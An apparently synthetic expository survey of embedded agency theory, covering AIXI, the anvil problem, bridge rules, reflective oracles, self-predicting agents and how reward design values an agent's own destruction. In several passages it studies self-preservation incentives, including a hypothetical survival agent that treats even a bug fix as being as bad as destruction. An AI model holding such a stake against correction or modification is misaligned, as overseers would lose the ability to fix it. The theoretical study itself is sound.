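# Specifying goals for embedded agents that model their own physical structure and survival

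## Agents, utility functions and the boundary between agent and world

An embedded agent is a decision-making system that is a physical part of the world it acts on. Most theory of rational choice instead describes a decision-maker that stands outside its world, takes in information from it and sends actions back. Specifying a goal for an embedded agent raises questions that never come up for an outside one, because the world can damage, copy, rewrite or destroy the agent while it pursues the goal.

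Suppose a company installs a robot to keep a storeroom floor clear of boxes, and the computer that runs it sits on a shelf in the same room. The company could score the robot on what its camera shows, but then taping a photograph of an empty floor over the lens would score as well as clearing the floor. It could score the state of the floor itself, but then someone has to specify which part of the robot's learned model of the room represents the floor. Either way, the company still has to decide how to score a future in which a box falls on the shelf and crushes the computer, and whether a second robot running a copy of the program counts as the first one continuing. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares separates the problem of induction, which is inferring from sensory data a universe that contains and computes the agent, from the problem of interaction, which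 is achieving complex goals in that universe. The storeroom questions are mostly about how to specify those goals.

### The standard definitions

An agent receives observations from its environment and sends actions back to it. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Subramanian, describes the environment with a set of states, a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the action, and a rule that gives the observation from the state. Many states may produce the same observation. A history is the sequence of actions and observations up to a given time. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for each history.

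A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome. Authors define outcomes differently, and much of the later argument depends on which definition they use. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, define an outcome as a history and assign it a number between 0 and 1. Russell and Subramanian define it as the sequence of states that the environment passes through. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) defines the utility function on trajectories, which contain the hidden states as well as the actions and observations. The storeroom robot can calculate a function of its history from its own records, but a function of the room's states may depend on things that its camera never picks up.

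The expected utility of a policy is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The classical argument for maximising it is a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which Levine states for lotteries, meaning probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes. The theorem applies if an agent can compare any two lotteries, its preferences never run in a circle, they do not flip abruptly when a probability changes slightly, and mixing both lotteries with the same third one does not change the preference between them. There is then a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries exactly as the agent does. This function is unique up to multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant. The theorem takes the set of outcomes as given and provides no method for choosing what to include in it.

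Agents often receive utility at each time step, and a horizon function sets the weight given to the utility at each future step. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent, whose utility is a reward signal contained in its observations, gives weight 1 to every step up to a fixed distance ahead. Their goal-seeking agent halves the weight with each step, so a goal reached three steps from now counts an eighth as much as one reached immediately. To choose an action, an agent calculates values recursively. The value of an action is the average value of the histories that might follow it, and the value of a history is its weighted utility plus the value of the best action available from there.

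*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a simple example. At every step the agent picks either action 1, which brings a reward of 1, or action 2, which brings a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The weights are 1/2 for the first step, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third, and so on. Always picking action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. For action 2, each step contributes the reward times the weight times the chance that the interaction is still running. The first step contributes 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2, the second contributes 2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/8, and the whole series 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … sums to 2/3. So the agent picks action 1. In the storeroom, action 2 might be a quicker route that brushes against the shelf with the computer on it.

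### The Solomonoff prior and AIXI

In that example the agent knows the odds. A robot in an unfamiliar room does not, and it needs some starting belief about which environment it is in. The most general proposal is the Solomonoff prior, a probability assignment over all computable environments. Imagine a universal computer, one that can run any program, and feed it a program written by coin flips. A particular 10-bit program turns up with probability 1/1024, and a particular 20-bit program about once in a million tries. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, write the resulting probability of a sequence of observations x as

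M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, leaving out any program that would still produce x with bits cut off its end. They present the formula as a union of two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the facts, and here every such program keeps some weight. Occam preferred the simplest, and here the shortest programs weigh most.

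The probabilities may add up to less than one because some programs print a few symbols and then nothing more. Such an assignment is called a semimeasure. As Wyeth and Hutter explain, no algorithm can identify and discard all of those programs, so the shortfall stays in the agent's beliefs and needs an interpretation. Some authors interpret it as the agent's chance of dying.

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, and it joins this prior to the pursuit of reward. The programs now take actions as input and return observations and rewards. Write ℓ(q) for the length of an environment program q, and R(π, q) for the total reward that policy π collects in q up to some final step. At the outset AIXI adopts the policy π that makes

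Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(π, q)

as large as possible, with the sum running over all environment programs. As the history grows, the programs that contradict it drop out. Exploration needs no rule of its own, since an action that reveals which environment is the true one raises the reward that the agent can expect later.

AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, though other agents may do better in a particular environment (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call this result fairly trivial because it is close to being AIXI's definition. AIXI is also uncomputable, so nobody can build it, but it is useful as a fully explicit account of what an ideal agent outside its world would do.

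### What embedding takes away

Wyeth and Hutter's *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. AIXI's actions respond to what it observes, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. It is usually compared to a person playing a video game. Demski and Garrabrant base their survey on the same comparison, calling the player Alexei and contrasting him with Emmy, an agent inside the world she is trying to change.

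Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can therefore treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures, and choose well by finding the input with the best output. Emmy has no such function to search, because her action is itself an event in the world. If the world also contains a copy of her with the same code and experiences, it is unclear whether she should count the copy's action as part of her own output. Even without copies, she can have trouble evaluating her options. Suppose she can take 5 dollars or 10 dollars, and knows her own program well enough to be certain that she will take the 10. The textbook way to calculate what would happen if she took the 5 is to divide by the probability that she takes it. That probability is zero, so the result is 0/0, which is undefined.

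Alexei and Emmy also differ in size relative to their worlds. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, whereas Emmy is smaller than her world. A complete model of that world would have to include a complete model of Emmy, with the model inside it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalises this difference in size. One example it gives of a suitable world is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to the state of their eight neighbours. An agent in such a world is a finite pattern of cells. The rule that runs the grid does all of the agent's computing, and the grid has more capacity than the agent, however large the pattern is.

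The same authors also recover part of the Cartesian picture. If the only outside cells that affect the agent's internal cells are its input cells, then the pattern is equivalent to a policy with a memory, acting on an environment that it partly observes. An embedded agent can therefore have a well-defined boundary, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that what lies inside will stay intact. Debris that arrives through the input cells can scramble the internal ones. The scrambled cells would still be equivalent to a policy, but the theorem doesn't establish whether they are still the same agent.

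Finally, Alexei can treat himself as "an unchanging indivisible atom" because he is outside the game. Emmy is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. She can improve those parts, and other things can break them, so her predictions about the world have to include herself. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) distinguishes models that predict observations from actions, actions from observations, or both together. The first kind is enough for Alexei, but Emmy also has to predict her own actions. AIXI's model of the world doesn't include its own actions as something to predict. This leads to the anvil problem, which is AIXI's failure to foresee that a falling weight could destroy the machine it runs on.

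Demski and Garrabrant divide the resulting research into decision theory, world-models, robust delegation (trust in successors) and the control of an agent's own subsystems. They discuss the content of the goal within two of these categories instead of giving it a separate one. It comes up under world-models, when a better theory of the world turns out not to contain the thing the goal was about, and under robust delegation, when an agent has to pass its goal on to a more capable successor.

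### Ranking programs from outside

Russell and Subramanian's theory of bounded optimality shows that an agent with a utility function need not store the function and consult it. They were concerned with computing time, which Levine also counts as a serious drawback of the classical picture. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every instant, but finding that action takes time. A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game will run out of time long before it finds the right move.

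Russell and Subramanian rank programs instead of actions. They take every program that a given machine can run and score it in each environment it might face, by applying the utility function to the resulting sequence of states. They then average each program's scores, weighted by how likely the environments are. The program with the highest average is bounded-optimal for that machine. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. At least one of them has the best expected result in tournament chess, though Russell and Subramanian admit that they cannot say which.

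The utility function in this scheme belongs to the designer. Russell and Subramanian write that an agent may contain an explicit copy of it, "but this is by no means required." In one of their toy problems, three decision procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds to run. If the deadline is at 6 seconds, their theorem for fixed deadlines selects the procedure with quality 0.5, run on its own. That procedure takes an input and recommends an action, but it need not contain the deadline, the quality scores or anything else from the calculation that selected it.

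If the robot computes its own score, scoring stops when its computer stops. The company's score can cover the floor for the whole year, including the months after a box has crushed the computer, and it can depend on corners of the room outside the cameras' view. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, extend the method to agents that the environment computes. They note again that the utility and horizon functions determine which initial program is best but need not appear in that program.

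Demski and Garrabrant object that this approach relies on a designer who considers reality from outside and selects an agent to put into it, whereas an embedded agent cannot reason from outside the universe. This objection seems right about a theory of reasoning, but it has less force against a way of stating goals, because the company is outside the robot, though still within the universe, and does have to choose a program.

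### Three choices

Orseau and Ring observe that once the environment computes the agent, one can ask formally who the agent is, where its boundary lies, and what it means for it to live and die. Anyone who writes an objective for such an agent answers these questions, on purpose or by default, through three choices.

One choice is what the utility function takes as its input. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* lists four candidates: states of the environment, internal states of the agent, observations, and actions. A machine that maximises the number of paperclips has a utility function over states of the environment. An agent that values only its own inner peace has one over internal states, an agent that builds itself a perfect virtual reality has one over observations, and an agent that just twitches has one over actions. For the storeroom robot, the four inputs would be the clear floor,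 the robot's belief that the floor is clear, the picture of a clear floor, and the motion of lifting boxes. The choice is easy to get wrong. Ring and Orseau mention a robot whose designers reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, hoping that it will explore, but it soon finds that turning in circles is optimal. The four candidates also assume a boundary between agent and environment. The robot's memory and camera are objects in the room, so a utility function over the state of the room can depend on them too. Some later proposals use none of the four candidates and make utility depend on which computations the universe runs.

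A designer must also choose how to value futures in which the agent no longer exists. Wyeth and Hutter's example implicitly assigned 0 to every step after the interaction ended. If each of those steps instead counts as some number c, with the same weights, dangers and rewards as before, always picking action 2 is worth 2/3 + (2/3)c, which exceeds the value of the safe policy when c is greater than 1/2. A positive c can be reasonable, because the storeroom floor may well stay clear for some time after the computer is gone. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem cannot determine c, because it assumes that the agent already ranks its own absence against every other possible outcome.

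The designer must also decide what counts as the agent continuing to exist. The company might repair the program, move it to a faster computer, run two copies, or let the robot write its own replacement. In Demski and Garrabrant's view, an embedded agent's future self is just another part of the environment, and keeping one's own goals stable is not deeply different from building a successor that shares them. An objective can still specify which future versions count as the agent. Ring and Orseau's survival agent has utility 1 at each step at which its code is identical to the original and 0 otherwise, so a one-character bug fix is as bad for it as being destroyed by a falling box. A utility function defined only on the state of the floor doesn't refer to the robot, so it assigns the same utility to a cleared floor whether the robot, another machine or a person moved the boxes.

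## How an agent can predict a world that contains it

Suppose the storeroom robot's objective gives a low score to futures in which its computer is scrap. This protects the computer only if the robot also predicts that it will stop making decisions if the computer is crushed. Without that prediction, the robot may model exactly where the computer sits and how much weight its casing can bear, and still plan to go on lifting boxes after the computer is crushed. Most work on the problem starts from AIXI, which by construction does not connect the agent's decisions to a physical computer.

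### The anvil problem

Rob Bensinger's version of the anvil problem assumes a machine powerful enough to run AIXI. The operators reward AIXI for scientific discoveries, and it does so well that they let it design its own experiments. It then drops an anvil on the machine running it to see what happens.

To decide whether to drop the anvil, AIXI gives the action "drop" to every program that still fits its history and looks at what each one prints for the following steps. One program may print a black screen, another random noise, and another an ordinary view of the laboratory. In Bensinger's presentation, every program prints forever, so each one predicts a next observation and reward, and none represents the end of the sequence. AIXI averages the predicted rewards and drops the anvil if the average is high enough. The Solomonoff prior does contain programs that stop printing, and the next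 section covers proposals to treat their weight as a chance of dying.

An obvious repair is to include programs with a halting instruction. Suppose one program fits everything AIXI has seen, and a second behaves identically except that it halts when the anvil fills the camera's view. If the halting clause takes 20 extra bits, the second program starts with about a millionth of the first one's weight. Evidence could change that ratio if the programs' predictions ever differed, but AIXI has never halted, so they have made the same prediction at every step. Their predictions will differ only when AIXI is destroyed, and it can't learn from the result after that.

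This argument is weakest in assuming that halting needs its own clause. Given a long enough record of the laboratory, AIXI might favour a program that simulates the physics of the whole room, including the computer, and in that simulation the anvil would break the computer without any special instruction. But the program must still print AIXI's observations, so it needs a rule for turning simulated physics into camera images. One possible rule prints whatever the simulated camera's circuits register, which becomes a blank once they break. Another calculates the view from where the lens used to be, and so keeps producing pictures of the laboratory after the impact. Both rules match every image so far, so AIXI gives more weight to whichever is shorter in its programming language.

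If the blank comes with a reward of zero, AIXI will probably leave the anvil alone. One AIXI specialist made a similar reply to Bensinger, saying that the end of all observations is not really different from a permanent blank with a fixed reward. So the argument doesn't prove that AIXI will destroy itself. It does show that AIXI's past observations can't settle the question, so the machine's safety depends on which programming language happens to be used.

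People who have never experienced death still conclude that they could die, because they see others die and believe their own thinking depends on the same sort of body. AIXI can watch anvils crush other computers and learn that those computers stop responding. To conclude that the same could happen to it, AIXI would also need the premise that its own observations and choices depend on a computer of that kind.

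Learned approximations of AIXI have a similar gap. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, analyses a model trained to imitate an ideal mixture of environments, using data collected by a fixed policy. Even a perfect training score guarantees that the model matches the ideal only for situations and actions that occurred in training. Elsewhere the model may predict anything, and an agent that plans with it tends to favour actions whose outcomes it predicts too optimistically. If a robot's training data contain no destroyed computers, it therefore has no guarantee of correctly predicting what the anvil would do to its own computer.

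The missing link also affects how AIXI plans for hardware upgrades. AIXI could learn a lot about its computer from its shadow, a reflection or written specifications. But its formula assumes that the same maximisation will choose all of its future actions, so an extra memory board can enter its plans as an object that changes later observations, but not as a cause of better decisions. The specialist who replied to Bensinger pointed out that AIXI has no use for such an upgrade, since it already computes perfectly, and that it can still learn to improve the rest of its robot body. This is a fair defence of AIXI, but a real machine modelled on it would have a lot to gain from more memory.

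In some tasks, even a perfect reasoner would also need to change its own program. In one simulated game, a robot carrying cargo worth $1 meets a trader carrying cargo worth $100. The trader will swap only if the first eight registers of the robot's memory hold a short program that visibly commits the robot to dropping its cargo. AIXI controls only the register that holds its next action, so it never makes the trade, no matter how many times it plays.

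### Thinking takes time and gives off heat

No real machine can run AIXI, so AIXItl, a computable version, considers only programs up to length l that run for at most t steps per turn. Soares argues that a bounded inductor of this kind gives probability zero to its own existence. To make one prediction, it has to run its candidate programs, some of them for the full t steps, and then combine the results, which takes more than t steps in total. The world that contains the inductor carries out all of those steps, so it also takes more than t steps per turn and isn't among the candidates.

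With l = 10 and t = 1,000, for example, AIXItl needs about a million steps per turn (on the order of t × 2^l), while the most demanding world it considers needs 1,000. Raising t doesn't help, because the inductor's own running time rises with it. The inductor may still predict its camera well with a coarse model that treats the computer as a warm box, but none of its hypotheses is a full model of the world that runs it. Soares concludes that an embedded agent has to reason about worlds it cannot compute. To do this, it must assign probabilities to the results of calculations it hasn't finished, and he found no satisfactory theory for assigning them.

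His Heating Up game concerns the physical side effects of computing. An agent faces a box that holds ten prizes. Action P takes one prize, and action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but working out how to do X means reversing a hash, which takes a great deal of computation. The box also contains a thermometer, and if the agent gives off too much heat, the box destroys everything inside. The payoff is the number of prizes the agent gets, so it is 0 after overheating, whichever action the agent then takes.

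In AIXI's framework, two agents that send the same actions to the same environment must have the same prospects, but in the Heating Up game they may not. An agent that chooses P immediately gets 1, while an agent that chooses P after hours of failing to reverse the hash gets 0. The payoff depends on how the agent arrived at the action, which the framework doesn't represent. Whether any agent can get the payoff of 10 depends on its hardware, since a cool enough machine might reverse the hash without setting off the thermometer.

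Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, thinks this example isn't very good. If an approximation of AIXI controls which computations run on its hardware, it will learn how they affect the temperature, just as it learns the effects of any other action. If it doesn't control them, the game is unfair. Wyeth prefers a case suggested by Samuel Alexander, in which a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site and radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory, making it misbehave. AIXI plans its future actions but never predicts them, so it would keep returning to the same room, each time planning to behave properly once inside. This seems the better example, because the robot could observe all its past failures and still not learn from them.

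### Bridge rules and naturalized induction

A complete physical description of the storeroom lists the position of every particle but doesn't specify which particles make up the robot's observations. The robot also needs a bridge rule to specify which physical events are its observations and actions. For example, the rule might identify the robot's observations with the charges in a certain block of memory. If the engineers plug in a second camera, the rule has to change. If a box crushes the memory, nothing matches the rule anymore, so a hypothesis could represent the end of the robot's experience without a halting clause.

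AIXI has one built-in bridge rule, that whatever the environment program prints at step n is the observation at step n. It can revise its beliefs about the program but not about the rule. A physical agent would have to learn both together, starting with more weight on simple universes and simple bridge rules. Defining such a learner is an open problem called naturalized induction. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, covered in a later section, replaces the bridge rule with a calculation of which programs a universe runs.

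Soares asks what would replace each part of Solomonoff's set-up. Solomonoff tests a predictor against all computable environments, but almost none of those contain the predictor. One could keep only the environments that do, but nobody has a good definition of what it means for a universe to contain an algorithm. The set must also include the real universe, whose physics may differ from what we expect.

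Solomonoff scores a predictor by the probability it gave to each observation it received. An embedded predictor can influence what it observes. It could build new sensors or make its surroundings easier to predict, for example by switching off the lights, and it isn't clear whether a good scoring rule should reward either. The last part is the prior, since a preference for short programs is easy to state for Turing machines but may be hard to state for whatever set of possible realities replaces them. In Soares's view, Orseau and Ring's framework for agents that the environment computes doesn't help much here because it takes the designer's beliefs about the environment as given.

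### The updateless reply

Some participants in the discussion of Bensinger's argument thought that updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, had already solved the problem. The theory treats a decision as a mathematical fact about what an algorithm outputs for a given input. Such facts have physical consequences. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no computer searching for a counterexample will ever find one, whatever the computer is made of. Similarly, if an algorithm outputs "lift" for a given input, every physical system that correctly runs it on that input will lift.

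An updateless agent has preferences over whole universes. It works out what each possible output would lead to in each universe it considers, then picks the output whose consequences it prefers. In the universes that contain its computer, it finds that dropping the anvil removes a large structure whose behaviour depended on its output. Unless its preferences are unusual, it will rank that outcome low. It also finds that building a faster machine to run the same algorithm would let its future outputs affect more of the world, so it can recognise the machine as an upgrade. Supporters say that the agent doesn't need a separate bridge rule, because it can look for proofs of the form "if my algorithm maps inputs to outputs in this way, this universe turns out like that."

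Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the theory might cover one aspect of bridge rules but was not a full solution. The version he could write down as an equation chooses the best map from sensory inputs to actions, so somebody must already have decided what counts as a sensory input. If the agent gains a new sensor, the old map no longer fits, and the equation provides no way to adapt it. An ideal mathematical reasoner might see that two encodings of the same sensory data should lead to matching decisions, but nobody has such a reasoner. The theory also lacks a prior over universes, a method for finding the processes in a universe that are equivalent to the agent, and a way to reason about a world too large to simulate.

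Dai accepted that choosing the prior was an unsolved problem, but suspected that much of the rest would follow from a good theory of uncertainty about mathematics, which any intelligent system needs anyway. Yudkowsky objected that reducing a problem to an unsolved one doesn't solve it. Yudkowsky seems to have been right that the reply relies on a reasoner nobody can specify, though it does describe what such a reasoner would do about the anvil.

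The updateless reply also changes the objective from reward received to preferences over universes. This protects the agent's body only indirectly. If the storeroom company's utility function counts the days the floor is clear, an updateless robot protects its computer because a working robot clears more floor. If an equally good replacement would arrive within the hour, the same robot has almost no reason to avoid a falling box.

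### Reflective oracles

Later formal repairs mostly keep AIXI's objective and enlarge its set of hypotheses. AIXI considers only computable environments, and AIXI itself is uncomputable, so no amount of evidence could convince it that the world contains an AIXI. A more powerful version that could consider such a world still couldn't consider one that contained itself. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) explains why. To use every program as a hypothesis, an inductor must avoid getting stuck on the ones that loop forever. An oracle that identifies which programs halt would solve this, but it works only for programs that don't use the oracle, and the inductor does use it.

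Suppose an oracle must also answer questions about programs that consult it. A program could then ask the oracle what it is about to return and return the opposite, making any definite answer wrong. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this contradiction by letting the oracle answer at random in borderline cases. A question to a reflective oracle names a program M, an input and a number p, and asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer yes or no at random, with any probability for each.

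The contrary program asks the oracle whether the program returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let q be the probability that the program returns 1. If q were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes and the program would always return 0, so q would be 0. If q were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer no and the program would always return 1, so q would be 1. Both cases are contradictory. But q = 1/2 is consistent, because the oracle may then answer by tossing a fair coin, and the program returns 1 half the time.

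Fallenstein and colleagues use such an oracle to build a version of Solomonoff induction. They convert every program that might loop forever into one that always produces an output. The inductor picks one of these programs at random, with shorter programs more likely, and calculates the probability that it would have produced the data so far. It keeps the program with that probability and otherwise starts again. Once it keeps a program, it runs that program to produce the next bit. A program with access to the oracle can carry out every step, so the inductor is one of its own hypotheses.

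The predictions of a reflective Solomonoff inductor provably converge to the true probabilities in any environment that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. This includes an environment that consults the inductor and outputs whichever bit the inductor considers less likely, in which case the inductor settles on a probability of 1/2. The corresponding agent, reflective AIXI, has hypotheses that contain other reflective AIXIs. If it learns that it lives in such a world, it roughly plays a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

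The real world contains no reflective oracles, as Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledge. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, showed that one such oracle is limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the oracle's answers, though nobody can tell when it has settled. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, extend the method to every computable game, including games whose rules the players don't know. They use it to ensure that each player gives positive probability to what the others will actually do, a condition called a grain of truth.

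Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. They think its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself. Taylor (writing as jessicata, 2015) also said in *Forum Digest* that reflective oracles did not completely solve naturalized induction.

Reflective AIXI still maximises the reward in its observations, like AIXI. The reflective oracle may even make it harder for the agent to represent its own end. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains that when a program sometimes fails to answer, the oracle divides the missing probability between 0 and 1, so that their probabilities always add up to one. Every hypothesis therefore predicts that another bit will arrive. Reflective AIXI can represent a world that contains a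 copy of its own algorithm, but it has no hypothesis in which its observations stop.

### Predicting one's own actions

The most direct way to make AIXI predict its own actions is to apply the Solomonoff prior to the whole history, including the actions. Wyeth and Hutter study the resulting agent, which they call joint AIXI. It still picks the actions with the highest expected reward, but it also treats each action it takes as evidence about which program generates the world.

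For example, suppose the storeroom robot considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, its circuits are sound and it lifts a box nine times out of ten when it should. Under the second, its circuits are damaged and it does so only one time in ten. If the robot then lifts a box when it should, the probability that its circuits are sound rises from 0.5 to 0.9. AIXI would learn nothing from having lifted the box, because its hypotheses don't predict its own actions.

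However, joint AIXI's actions, like AIXI's, come from an uncomputable calculation, so no program in its prior generates them. Half of the history therefore comes from a source outside the agent's hypotheses, and the usual learning guarantees no longer apply. Wyeth and Hutter test the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions, in a very simple environment where each observation repeats the last action. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of this rule. The probability it assigns to the whole sequence of observations shrinks towards zero, whereas under AIXI's prior that probability stays above a fixed positive number.

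The problem arises partly because the Solomonoff prior loses probability to programs that stop producing output. Rescaling the predictions at each step so that they sum to one lets the agent learn every deterministic environment that keeps producing observations, even when the actions are adversarial. Wyeth and Hutter left the case of random environments open. They also note that joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never choose the ones that make its predictions fail. So their negative theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't establish that the agent would fail in practice.

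Kusum shows that a reflective predictor doesn't need this rescaling. For any computable rule that fixes some of the bits in a sequence, the predictor's probability for the correct bit tends to 1 at the positions the rule covers, even if an adversary chooses the other bits. The proof compares the reflective predictor with a hybrid that follows the rule wherever it applies and copies the reflective predictor everywhere else. The hybrid can be computed from the reflective predictor's forecasts, so it belongs to the class of hypotheses. The reflective predictor's total error can therefore exceed the hybrid's by only a fixed amount, which depends on the length of the rule.

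For a rule that takes 100 bits to describe, Kusum's bound implies that, ignoring a constant, the expected number of predictions off by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500, however long the sequence. The result also covers rules that fix only the probability of a bit, a case that is still open for the ordinary Solomonoff predictor. If the adversary's bits are the actions and the remaining bits are the observations, the theorem covers the kind of example on which joint AIXI fails. The theorem is only about prediction and doesn't involve an objective.

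Wyeth combines the two ideas in an agent he calls self-reflective AIXI, which uses reflective Solomonoff induction to predict actions and observations together. It plans one step at a time. For each available action, it estimates the reward that would follow, given its prediction of what it will actually do later. At the nuclear site, this agent can learn that it misbehaves in the radioactive room and decide to stay out.

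Self-reflective AIXI can be too cautious because it predicts its own future actions instead of assuming that it will follow its plan. In an example that Wyeth credits to Diffractor, an agent wants to cross to another island. It can swim very well, but it could also choose to sink after jumping in. A conventional planner jumps because it intends to swim. Self-reflective AIXI may stay on the beach because it has never jumped before and isn't sure that it will swim. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in its own future behaviour would act almost optimally, but he has since marked the theorem as broken because the agent may underestimate the value of actions that it doesn't normally take. The agent's objective is still the discounted sum of rewards.

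*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops self-prediction into a general framework. Its agents hold beliefs about which universe they are in, and each candidate universe includes the agent, how it learns, and its surroundings. If the true universe is among the candidates, the agent's predictions converge to the truth, even when other agents are learning at the same time. Reflective oracles provide a set of candidate universes that meets this condition and includes every computable universe.

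A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the same code can describe both. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore leads each agent to expect that others will behave somewhat as it does. This changes how it plays games against copies of itself. Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so defecting is the rational choice in classical game theory. But if an agent expects the other to match its choice with probability q, cooperating is worth 3q on average and defecting q + 5(1 − q), so cooperating is better when q is above 5/7.

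Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to what they call subjective embedded equilibria. In these equilibria, each agent's policy is approximately the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. These agents come closest to what the anvil problem requires, since a hypothesis can describe the laws governing changes in the agent's own behaviour, and damage could be one cause of those changes. But they too maximise reward, and the framework assigns no value to the agent's destruction beyond the rewards the agent predicts will follow.

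*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) goes further and removes the model of the environment. Its agent, AIQI, predicts the total discounted reward that will follow each action, given how it actually behaves, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI becomes almost optimal in the long run if its hypotheses contain a grain of truth. The same method gives a cleaner proof for Self-AIXI, an earlier agent that is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment.

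Such theorems imply little about survival, as Kim and Lee's standard of optimality shows. AIQI has to explore, so at every step it picks a random action with some small probability. If that probability is 1 percent and one of ten available actions drops an anvil on the machine, the agent has at least a 63 percent chance of dropping it within a thousand steps. The theorem compares the reward the agent can expect from its current situation onward with the most any policy could get from there. In Kim and Lee's model the interaction never ends, so destruction would have to appear as a reward of zero at every later step. No policy could get more than zero after that, so the destroyed agent counts as optimal.

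## How an objective assigns a value to the agent's own end

Ordinary AIXI, unlike Reflective AIXI, has hypotheses in which its observations stop, so its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than one. If they add up to 0.97, the objective needs a value for the missing 0.03. AIXI's definition doesn't state this value but implies that it is zero.

### Missing probability as death

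Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. Write P(e | h, a) for the probability of receiving observation e, with its reward, after history h and action a. The chance of death at that step is

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ P(e | h, a),

where the sum runs over all possible next observations. An agent that receives no observation also takes no further action, because its policy gives actions only for histories that end in an observation. This definition counts time in observations, so a robot that loses power overnight and wakes to its next camera image hasn't died.

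Death could also be defined as a state that the agent can never leave, in which it receives the same observation and reward at every step. Martin and colleagues prove that the two definitions give every policy the same value if the reward in that state is 0. They move the missing probability onto a special death observation. Sequences without this observation keep their old probabilities and rewards, and in the remaining sequences the steps after death add nothing to the policy's value. AIXI therefore behaves as if it received a reward of 0 at every step after death.

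Two theorems describe how an agent that knows the true probabilities of its environment treats an action that is certain to kill it at once. If no reward is negative and some available action has a value above zero, the agent never takes the fatal action. If all rewards are negative and a fatal action is available, the agent takes it. Neither theorem covers actions that only risk death, and an agent with positive rewards may still accept such a risk if the possible reward is large enough.

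### Why subtracting a constant can reverse the choice

Suppose the storeroom robot can either live for ten steps, with a reward of 0.2 at each, or die now, and that all steps count equally. Living is worth 2 and dying is worth 0, so the robot prefers to live. Now subtract 1 from every reward. Living is worth 10 × (−0.8) = −8, while dying is still worth 0 because it includes no rewards to subtract from, so the robot prefers to die. Subtracting any amount greater than 0.2 reverses the preference in this way.

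For an agent that cannot die, the same subtraction does not change which option is better. If the agent in the example stood idle for ten steps at a reward of 0 instead of dying, the totals for working and idling would be 2 and 0 before the subtraction and −8 and −10 after it, so working would be better both times. In general, adding a constant c to every reward raises a policy's value by c times the expected total weight of the steps the agent lives through. That weight is the same for every policy if the agent cannot die, but if it can, the weight is larger for policies that keep it alive longer.

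This is consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which permits adding the same constant to the utility of every outcome. The outcomes here are whole lives, so subtracting 1 from the reward at each step takes 10 from a ten-step life and nothing from an immediate death. The result is a different utility function. A designer who treats the zero point of the reward scale as arbitrary therefore unintentionally sets a value on the agent's death.

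Subtracting c from every reward affects the agent's choices in the same way as giving it a reward of c for each step after its death. In Wyeth and Hutter's example of a safe action and a dangerous one, subtracting 1/2 from every reward makes always acting safely worth 1/2 and always taking the dangerous action worth (2 − 1/2)/3, which is also 1/2. The two policies also tie if the rewards stay the same and each step after death counts as 1/2.

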